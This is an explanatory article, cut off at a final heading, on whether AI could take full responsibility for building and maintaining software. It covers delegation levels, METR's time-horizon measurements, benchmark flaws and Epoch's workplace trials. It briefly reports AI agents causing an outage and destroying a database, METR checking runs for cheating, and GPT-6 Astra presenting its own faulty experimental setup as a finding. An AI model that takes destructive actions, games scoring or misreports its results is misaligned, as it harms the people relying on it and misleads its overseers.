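# Will AI Take Full Responsibility for Building and Maintaining Software, and What Would It Take to Be Ready?

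## What would it mean for AI to take full responsibility for software?

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a computer program should do, building it, and keeping it running for as long as people depend on it. AI entered this work as autocomplete that finished a line of code while the programmer typed. In 2025 companies began to sell coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, edit files, run programs and correct themselves over many steps towards a software goal. By mid-2026 the AI developer Anthropic credited its own model with more than 80% of the code merged into its production systems in a recent month, according to Gradient Institute's *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer by Alberto Chierici.

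Chierici compares writing code to drafting a paragraph, and building software to publishing and maintaining a public-service system that thousands of people depend on. An AI that writes every line of a program has taken over the drafting. Somebody still decides what the program is for, whether a change is safe to release, what to do when the program fails, and when to shut it down.

### One change to a payment service

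Suppose an online shop runs a service that charges customers' cards. Some customers lose their phone connection halfway through a purchase, press "Pay" again, and later complain that the shop charged them twice. A product manager, who decides what the engineers work on, has to choose whether fixing this comes before the forty other requests on the list.

The next part is setting the requirements. "Never charge anyone twice" is incomplete, because a customer may want to buy two identical coffees within a minute. Somebody has to decide what counts as the same payment, how long the service should keep a record of it, and which mistake is worse when it's unclear whether a payment is a duplicate. The answers depend on the cost of refunds and the patience of customers, and no one can work them out from the existing code.

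In the design step, an engineer decides how the software will work. Here, the shop's app attaches a unique number to each attempted payment. The service stores that number with the result, and if the same number arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of charging the card. The engineer also decides where to keep the numbers and what should happen when that store is unavailable. The next step is writing the code, which leaves a person only small choices if the design was good. The last step is writing tests, which are small automated checks that the program behaves as intended. Whoever writes them decides which failures to look for, such as two identical requests arriving in the same millisecond.

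The author now submits a pull request, a proposed change to a program that others check before it enters the main version. In this check, called code review, someone other than the author decides whether the change solves the customers' problem and whether the next engineer will be able to follow it. The card industry's security standard, as reprinted on the site WithPCI, permits automated review. If a person does the review, that person must not be the author, and management must approve the change before release. Approval for the live system is separate, and the guidance WithPCI reprints calls for it to come from individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact. For financial firms in the European Union, Advisera's *Article 17* reproduces a stricter rule, which requires the functions that approve a change to be independent of those that request and implement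 it.

Teams usually release a change in stages, starting with a small share of customers. Someone decides how small that share should be and what result would make them reverse the change. EU financial firms must test material changes beforehand and have arrangements for rolling them back, as Aquilina explains for Malta's financial regulator in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*.

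After release, engineers decide which measurements should set off an alarm. An EU regulation on EUR-Lex requires financial firms to rank their alerts so that staff can handle incidents within a set time, during and outside working hours. Suppose the store of payment numbers fills up one night and the service starts to refuse every payment. Restoring yesterday's version would bring back an old fault, so the engineer on call can either switch off the duplicate check and risk charging people twice, or leave it on and lose all sales until morning. The engineer, who is tired, has a few minutes to make this business decision, using authority the company granted in advance.

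Years of smaller work follow. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), for instance, requires a company to install patches for critical security holes within one month of their release. When the shop eventually moves to another payment system, someone has to check whether any customer's app still relies on the old one, and decide how long to keep its records and when to delete it.

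### Maintenance and its share of the cost

Maintenance covers all work on software after its first release, including repairs, security updates, adaptation to other systems, and new features. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance*, includes disposal but excludes day-to-day operation, such as backup and recovery. The night-time repair involves both maintenance and operation.

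The usual estimate comes from the software engineer Robert Glass, who puts maintenance at 40 to 80% of what an organisation spends on a piece of software, and 60% on average (quoted from his book in eight2late's *Maintenance matters*, 2009). An early survey of 69 organisations, *Characteristics of application software maintenance*, mentions rough estimates of up to 75–80%, and *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites one of about 90%. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, puts operations and maintenance at about 80% of the more than $100 billion that federal agencies spend on information technology each year, though that total includes hardware and daily running. These figures are counted too differently to average meaningfully, but a fair reading is that maintenance takes more than half of software spending.

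How maintenance money is spent matters more here than maintenance's exact share of total cost. Glass attributes roughly 60% of maintenance cost to enhancements and only about 17% to correcting errors. If maintenance is 60% of the total, error correction accounts for about a tenth of a program's lifetime cost, and enhancement for more than a third. SWEBOK's *Chapter 5*, from a standard guide to the profession's knowledge, similarly reports that over 80% of maintenance is something other than fixing faults. An AI that could repair every reported bug would therefore have taken over a rather small part of the job. Most of the rest is working out what an old system should do next and adding it without breaking what people already rely on.

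### Capability, delegation and accountability

"Taking responsibility" combines three distinct things: the ability to do the work (capability), permission to do it without someone's approval (delegation), and the obligation to answer for the result (accountability).

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* separates capability, delegation and accountability in its rules for contributing to Linux, the operating system on much of the world's servers. Anyone who uses AI to find a bug must also have it write the fix, because the document holds that an assistant able to find a bug can, except in very rare cases, fix it too. The assistant may also test the fix, but it "must never send anything itself" and leaves its result for a person to review. That person takes full responsibility for the contribution, and only they may add the "Signed-off-by" line that legally certifies it.

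Engineers at Amazon's cloud business let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and an outage followed in December 2025. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, recounts this from a Financial Times report, along with Amazon's reply that the cause was "user error". The engineers had delegated the action, but on Amazon's account they were still at fault.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow task. Test scores therefore can't show how much responsibility a company has handed to AI. Reaching the Automated Coder milestone wouldn't show this either. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines that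 milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, but such a company might still want a person to approve every release.

### A ladder of delegation

Researchers have proposed several scales for the handover of software to AI, often modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. The scales differ in how many levels they have and what they measure. Four levels are enough to classify the evidence.

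| Rung | What the AI does | What people do | In the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggestions | Offers code | Apply every change themselves | An engineer accepts a suggested line |
| 2. Approved changes | Plans, writes and tests a whole change | Read it, then approve or reject it | A reviewer merges the duplicate-charge fix |
| 3. Unread changes | Also merges and releases, within a policy | Write the requirements and the policy, look at results | The fix goes live and nobody has read its code |
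| 4. Chosen changes | Also decides which changes to make | Set a standing aim, watch, intervene | The AI spots the double charges and puts them ahead of other work |

The second rung covers a wide range of roles. The programmer Dan Shapiro, whose scale Willison (2026) summarises, separates a person who works alongside the model and reads every line from one who has become a full-time reviewer of AI-written code, though both still read the code before they approve it.

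By its own account, at least one software team has already reached the third rung. In November 2025, *The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering* (Gröpler, Klepke et al., 2025) set out the expectations of a consortium of more than 30 European companies and universities. It predicted that AI would deliver bug fixes in well-understood areas without human-managed steps, and called this "currently unthinkable". Three months later, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) described a team at the company StrongDM that forbids people to write or review code. The team supplies specifications and "scenarios", end-to-end descriptions of what a user should be able to do, and its agents write and rerun the software until it satisfies them. The people on the team still decide what to build.

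Companies can also take back responsibility they have given to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that after a run of outages in early 2026, an Amazon executive planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes, though Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) notes that a spokesperson disputed the account of a new review process. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording the evidence behind agents' work, would make such reductions automatic. An agent could merge and release code within a policy only while its record met a set standard for that class of task, and would drop to a lower level of autonomy when its results worsened.

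On the fourth rung, the AI is given an aim and finds the work for itself. In *Agentic Software Engineering*, Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that is told to "ensure the reliability of the payment service" and turns that mandate into a list of technical goals. One level higher they place an agent that could do this in any unfamiliar field, which they judged did not yet exist. A separate group, Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), draws the same boundary by authority in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, separating permission to carry out a task from permission to start one that nobody asked for. Their top level adds the power to rearrange who does what, humans included.

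Full responsibility means holding the fourth rung for the whole life of the software. The AI would choose the changes, release them, make urgent decisions at three in the morning and plan the software's retirement, without a person approving each step. The third rung falls short even if the code is good, because people still choose the work, which is a large part of what maintenance money pays for. Even the fourth rung is only a degree of delegation. Hassan and colleagues hold that software goals embody values and trade-offs that need "accountable human ownership" however able agents become. A customer who is charged twice will look for a company to answer for it, however the law eventually treats such software. Stanford Law School's commentary *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* finds existing regulation unprepared for software no one has reviewed.

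### Engineers who maintain the process

Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg (2026), in *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact*, offer the most developed picture of what would be left for engineers if machines did all this, and call it deliberately extreme. They observe that the knowledge of how to build software is now mostly in people's heads. They imagine a company writing that knowledge down, as background documents and as "skills", which are procedures an agent can carry out, until the whole process exists as files. Agents working from those files form an "engine" that turns requirements into software.

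Engineers would then maintain the engine. To fix the double charges, they would trace the fault to the skill that had led the engine to overlook repeated requests, correct and test that skill, and let the engine produce the payment service again, rather than edit the service themselves. In the final stage, the engine becomes part of the product, so the payment service can redesign itself in response to its users. People oversee it and handle the cases it passes up to them. The three researchers' argument doesn't depend on the extreme case, only on an engine becoming as reliable as the human process, and cheaper, for some kinds of system. They write that safety-critical systems may follow later, "if at all".

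In interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, four practitioners from financial technology, medical technology, cars and telecommunications rated the scenario of AI taking full responsibility for software on a scale from 1 to 5. Three rated its plausibility 5. Two said that parts of industry already work this way. One of these two, the head of AI at a telecommunications firm, wants an engine "as reliable as a compiler", the program that translates code into machine instructions and that programmers rarely question. The financial-technology architect rated the scenario's desirability only 3 because jobs would be lost.

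The dissenter, an AI engineering lead in the car industry called participant C, gave plausibility a 2. C expects software engineering to become automatic "in some way" but doubts that anyone can write all of it down, citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". For example, an experienced reviewer may distrust a change to the payment service well before being able to explain why. Frattini and colleagues answer that the engine must call in a human wherever such tacit knowledge is needed. That helps only if the engine can recognise those places, and missing tacit knowledge is easy to overlook. C's objection would be weaker if models have learned some of this knowledge from the code they were trained on, but the interviews can't show how much they have learned.

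We can't conclude much else from the ratings. The researchers recruited whoever was available, all four participants hold leading roles, and three have AI in their job title. The same person presented the vision and collected the scores, which may have raised them. "Plausible" meant only that the scenario may possibly happen. Even if the sample had been random, three out of four agreeing would be consistent with anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the profession agreeing. The two reports of existing practice are stronger evidence than the ratings, because one true example is enough to show that a practice exists, though not how common it is. Frattini and colleagues plan to build a prototype engine for a limited class of systems. They also plan to watch whether companies start testing and versioning their skills as they do code, and repairing a faulty skill before changing the product.

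## How long a software task can AI finish on its own?

The usual measure of how much software work an AI can do unaided is its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that task length was a promising guide to difficulty because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than doing any single one.

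A two-hour horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI spends on them. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples. Each task has a program that scores the result and written instructions that have to contain everything a newcomer needs.

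METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. About four people typically attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average on a logarithmic scale. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

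The models come next. METR runs each one six times on every task, inside a scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results of its actions. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. METR now has a list of successes and failures at different human times, and it fits a curve to them:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂ t

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, in minutes, and p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task of that length. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and ln is the natural logarithm. α is the logarithm of the odds on a one-minute task, and it measures the model's general ability. β measures how quickly success falls off with length. Each time t doubles, log₂ t rises by one and the odds are multiplied by e^(−β), where e is about 2.718. METR picks the α and β that best match the results,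 and gives less weight to large families of similar tasks.

At a success rate of 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. For any other success rate q, the horizon is

t(q) = t(50%) ÷ 2^( ln( q / (1 − q) ) / β )

The distance between the 50% horizon and any stricter one therefore depends on β alone.

### Results up to early 2026

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached nearly an hour. In January 2026 METR expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or repaired tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of these estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6.

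| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
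| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The revision left the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. For models released from 2023 onwards, it shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for recent ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Its choice of tasks can therefore noticeably change the measured speed of progress, even with the same models and method.

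METR first estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete 14.5-hour tasks 50% of the time and tasks of about 63 minutes 80% of the time. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Two days later Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the 50% figure as about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doesn't take that number literally, and its interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide to justify doing so.

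### From 50% success to 99%

No company would release changes to a payment service that fail half the time. At a 99% success rate, the same curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 9 seconds, based on the original February figures. In those figures, the 50% horizon of 870 minutes is 13.8 times the 80% horizon of 63 minutes, or 3.79 doublings. The logarithm of the odds changes by ln 4, or 1.39, between the two, so the curve's slope, β, is 1.39 ÷ 3.79, or about 0.37. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1, with a logarithm of 4.60. Dividing that by β gives about 12.6 doublings, so the 99% horizon is roughly 6,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon.

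| Success rate | Length of task implied by the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes |
| 90% | 14 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

The lower rows are poor guides to what the model can do, because the formula has a single slope, so a change in the estimate for long tasks also changes the estimates for short ones. Lowering the 50% horizon to the revised 12 hours, with the 80% horizon unchanged, raises the 99% horizon to 13 seconds, although the model now looks weaker. Raising the 50% horizon to 66 hours, the top of the confidence interval, cuts the 99% horizon to a quarter of a second. An AI that improved only on week-long projects would therefore seem to have become unreliable at tasks a person does almost instantly.

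Actual results on short tasks also contradict the line. METR found in 2025 that models succeeded almost 100% of the time on tasks that take people a few minutes, but the curve gives Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, only 95% at three minutes. Nguyen and Fithian let the relation between human time and difficulty bend and found that 2-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than 30-minute tasks, which is a reason to expect such misfits. Their bent curves were better than straight lines at predicting results left out of the fitting. A single slope shared by all models also predicted those results better than a separate slope for each model, which suggests that part of Opus 4.6's unusually gentle slope is noise.

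METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. One broken scoring program per hundred tasks would account for every failure that a 99% threshold allows. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. The 80% figure is better supported than anything below it in the table, and even at that level AI fails one in five tasks that take a person an hour.

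A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell these groups apart beforehand would get far more reliable work from GPT-5 than its average suggests, but the time horizon doesn't measure whether the model or its user can do so.

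Anyone leaving an agent to work overnight would want to know whether an hour of good progress makes failure in the next hour less likely. METR's curve can't show that it does, as Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Several analysts had concluded from the curve that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on, because success falls more slowly with task length than it would under a constant risk per minute. But the curve would have the same shape if the risk were constant within each task and higher in some tasks than in others. The model would often succeed at both sorts of task when they were short, but nearly all its successes on long tasks would come from the low-risk sort, so the average success rate would fall more slowly.

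Zhao offers a quick check: if a model's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, its success curve is compatible with both a constant and a rising risk of failure. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is about one fourteenth. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and in METR's older data they are evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models. That result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. For now, an AI's good performance in the first hour of a task is weak evidence of how it will perform in the second.

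### Harder tasks and the tests of judgement

By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Cotra wrote that its set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the enlarged set "nearly saturated". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for adding too few tasks and calls for ones that take people between 16 hours and five days. The criticism is fair, but several skilled people must spend days on each such task to calibrate it. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others.

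In June, METR gave up on a full measurement of Claude Mythos 5 and instead ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The evaluation looked for an upper limit to the model's abilities but didn't find one (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. However, it sometimes misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, and on a separate, open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. METR judged that the model probably couldn't reliably take over all the research and development in a cutting-edge project lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

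The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was similarly uneven. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer. METR thought full automation of AI research unlikely, though it was uncertain. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

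On 20 November 2026, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results for public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Its full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The update extends the time-horizon plot with more open-ended tasks and with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months, which matches the January revision's figure for models since 2023 rather than the seven months in the 2025 paper.

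Estimates of the current frontier in hours vary enormously. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reconstructs a popular method that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR hours. This method puts the 80% horizon of the best models on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon was 63 minutes in February, so the estimate would imply a doubling about every six weeks, twice as fast as any pace in METR's January figures. Naam thinks the estimate is much too high, and the implied speed is a good reason to agree that it shouldn't be used in place of a measurement.

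The November update's most informative results for software engineering come from tasks that no program can score. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Designing an evaluation is like making the first decisions about the payment service, before anyone writes code. The designer must decide what is worth finding out, foresee how a model could score well without the ability being tested, and judge whether the result would change anyone's mind. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

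A result of zero is hard to interpret, because METR's staff design evaluations for a living and have a high standard for "useful", and because the count doesn't show how close the best designs came. But the failures resemble what METR saw in June, when Mythos 5 could do the work but chose poor goals, and both are unlikely to be accidents of task design. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the report, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He added that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

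### Tidy tasks and automatic scoring

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that researchers, engineers and businesspeople circulate METR's plot, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR doesn't claim this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR calls them much "cleaner" than most paid work. In the payment service, adding a check for repeated payment numbers could be a METR task, but deciding whether two identical coffee charges within a minute are one purchase or two could not.

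Naam tries to measure how much this matters, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's work inside the two companies. In Naam's analysis, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 12 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Converting the same models' benchmark scores into task lengths gives figures 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also answers three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. The first objection could shrink the ratios a good deal, given how fast task lengths grow in the conversion, but it wouldn't change the 12- and 9-minute figures, which come from the companies' own data.

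METR's defenders can accept a gap of this size. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and when it looked at other fields it found different horizons but similar exponential growth. If untidy work followed the same trend from a lower start, a 33-fold gap would put it about five doublings behind, or less than two years at the pace since 2023. The growth rate therefore matters more to the argument than the gap. Naam contends that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predict. If that claim holds up, it damages METR's case more than the gap does, but it covers only one company and four months.

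Automatic scoring raises a related problem, and I think a deeper one.

Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the result. METR's main tasks can be checked this way, so they test AI on the kind of work its training suits best. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The tidiness of the tasks might affect only how long the time horizon is, but reliance on automatic checks could also affect how fast it grows. The November judgement tasks address this directly, and repeating them on successive models would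 show whether performance on them is catching up.

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* also makes the narrower complaint that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, the commercial tools through which many engineers use these models. METR now lists both among the scaffolds it chooses from when it prepares an evaluation.

### Timings from people new to the code

METR's contractors start without knowing the code, and METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who had maintained the code for years might need only 40 minutes. If familiarity cut every task to a third of its time, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would become 4 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because every model's horizon would shrink by the same factor. It would change if familiarity helped more on long tasks than on short ones, which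 is plausible for work in a large, old program.

The human timings are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to account for failed human attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equal to about five months of progress at the pace since 2023. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks. This has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

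### Is the growth faster than exponential?

Exponential growth means a constant doubling time, but in the January figures the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. Either faster-than-exponential growth or a one-time increase in the growth rate would produce this pattern. Such an increase could have come, for instance, when developers began to use reinforcement learning heavily on tasks with checkable answers. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. METR compared several curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That comparison predates most of the apparent acceleration.

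There is also a theoretical argument for the faster curve. A good engineer who can finish a one-month project can usually finish a two-month one, so an AI with the same general skills might have no limit to its horizon, and exponential growth from 12 hours would never reach that point. In METR's formula, however, an unlimited horizon requires β to fall to zero, meaning that task length no longer affects success. Length does affect people's success, since METR's contractors fail more often on longer tasks.

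Part of the acceleration may come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian argue that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. GPT-4 started below that range or near its lower end, and its successors passed through it between 2023 and early 2025. The scale can't explain all of the acceleration, because the horizon still doubled in a little under four months during the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, when it was entirely above that range. It is harder to tell whether the doubling time is still shrinking. An exponential, which has a constant doubling time, and a hyperbola, which has a shrinking one, differ most at the longest horizons, where METR has the fewest tasks and the human times are mostly estimates.

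## Can AI do the rest of the job, from mergeable changes to years of maintenance?

METR's time-horizon tasks end once a program has scored the result. But in a real software project, a maintainer, the person who looks after the code, must accept a change, and then other people have to run it and build on it for years.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

From 2024 until early 2026, the best-known test of AI on real code was SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the AI receives an open-source project's code as it was before a past bug fix, along with a description of the bug, and must write its own fix. The benchmark then checks the AI's fix by running the tests that the project's developers wrote for the original one.

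OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove impossible tasks from an older set, but stopped using it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the company investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

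One of OpenAI's examples comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. The tests load a function called "get_annotation" by name, so a repair that gives the function another name fails before the tests check its behaviour. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' original pull request repaired three faults, but the description given to the AI covers only one. Models often repair that fault correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

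Multiplying OpenAI's two percentages shows that at least 16% of the tasks in the whole benchmark have faulty tests, and the best model at the time was failing only 19% of the tasks. A model could still pass some of the faulty ones, but it may do so from memory. OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that has memorised the original Pylint repair will give the function the right name. By then, a higher score could reflect better recall as easily as better engineering.

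The benchmark was also too lenient, because it checked only whether code passed tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. They would have asked for changes to many that had passed the automated tests.

In the payment service, for example, a fix for the double charges might pass every test and still copy the same block of code into four places. Customers wouldn't notice, but the next engineer to change that code would have to find all four copies. The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, though. Reviewers also often ask human authors for changes, so a fairer comparison would let the AI revise its code after review.

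### FrontierCode and the maintainer's decision

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around that decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means in their own project.

In each task, the agent gets the project's code and a single reported issue to work on alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading, which combines tests hidden from the agent with a rubric (a list of requirements) written by the maintainer. The rubric covers whether the change behaves correctly, leaves the rest of the program working, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions. Cognition also assesses the quality of the agent's own tests and whether the agent changed code unrelated to the issue.

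Rubrics leave room for judgement, so Cognition's researchers check every task by hand. Cognition reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate, the share of bad changes its grading accepts, is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. This is a relative reduction, so if SWE-Bench Pro accepted 20% of bad changes, FrontierCode would still accept about 4%.

FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, again grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. One of the strongest models available therefore meets only about half of the benchmark's requirements. AI would presumably do better on an ordinary team's routine changes, because FrontierCode's developers look for hard issues. But someone has already found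 each issue and decided that it deserves a fix, which is part of the job in a company.

The number also warrants some caution because Cognition and Anthropic both sell coding tools. Epoch AI's assessment of version 1.1's quality as a benchmark was "Not enough info".

A model's general ranking is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall Epoch Capabilities Index, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but calls it bad at software engineering.

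### Epoch's trial on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has tried a broader test, giving models the work its own employees do. Researcher Anson Ho started this in early 2026 with tasks from his own job, for *How close is AI to taking my job*, and the agents failed all of them.

In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much context as a new hire would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

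Epoch graded the results against the standard it sets for employees, where 100% would mean it could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

A score of 65% doesn't put a model two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, as Hong and colleagues point out. A model can also have a high average score but finish few tasks. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each, independently of the rest, it would meet all 20 only 36% of the time.

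The most instructive failure came from GPT-6 Astra, which had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An on-call engineer who made the same mistake would look for a fault in the payment service when the alarm itself was faulty. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. The models generally did better at clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than at work where they had to infer what was wanted or judge what a result meant.

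Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models fell short of the employee standard, including the two in the title, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method probably understates progress, because a test that drops the tasks AI has mastered will keep showing failures even after AI does much of the job. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch's work is also mostly research, so for software engineering its results are more relevant to setting requirements and interpreting evidence than to writing code.

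### One program through many changes

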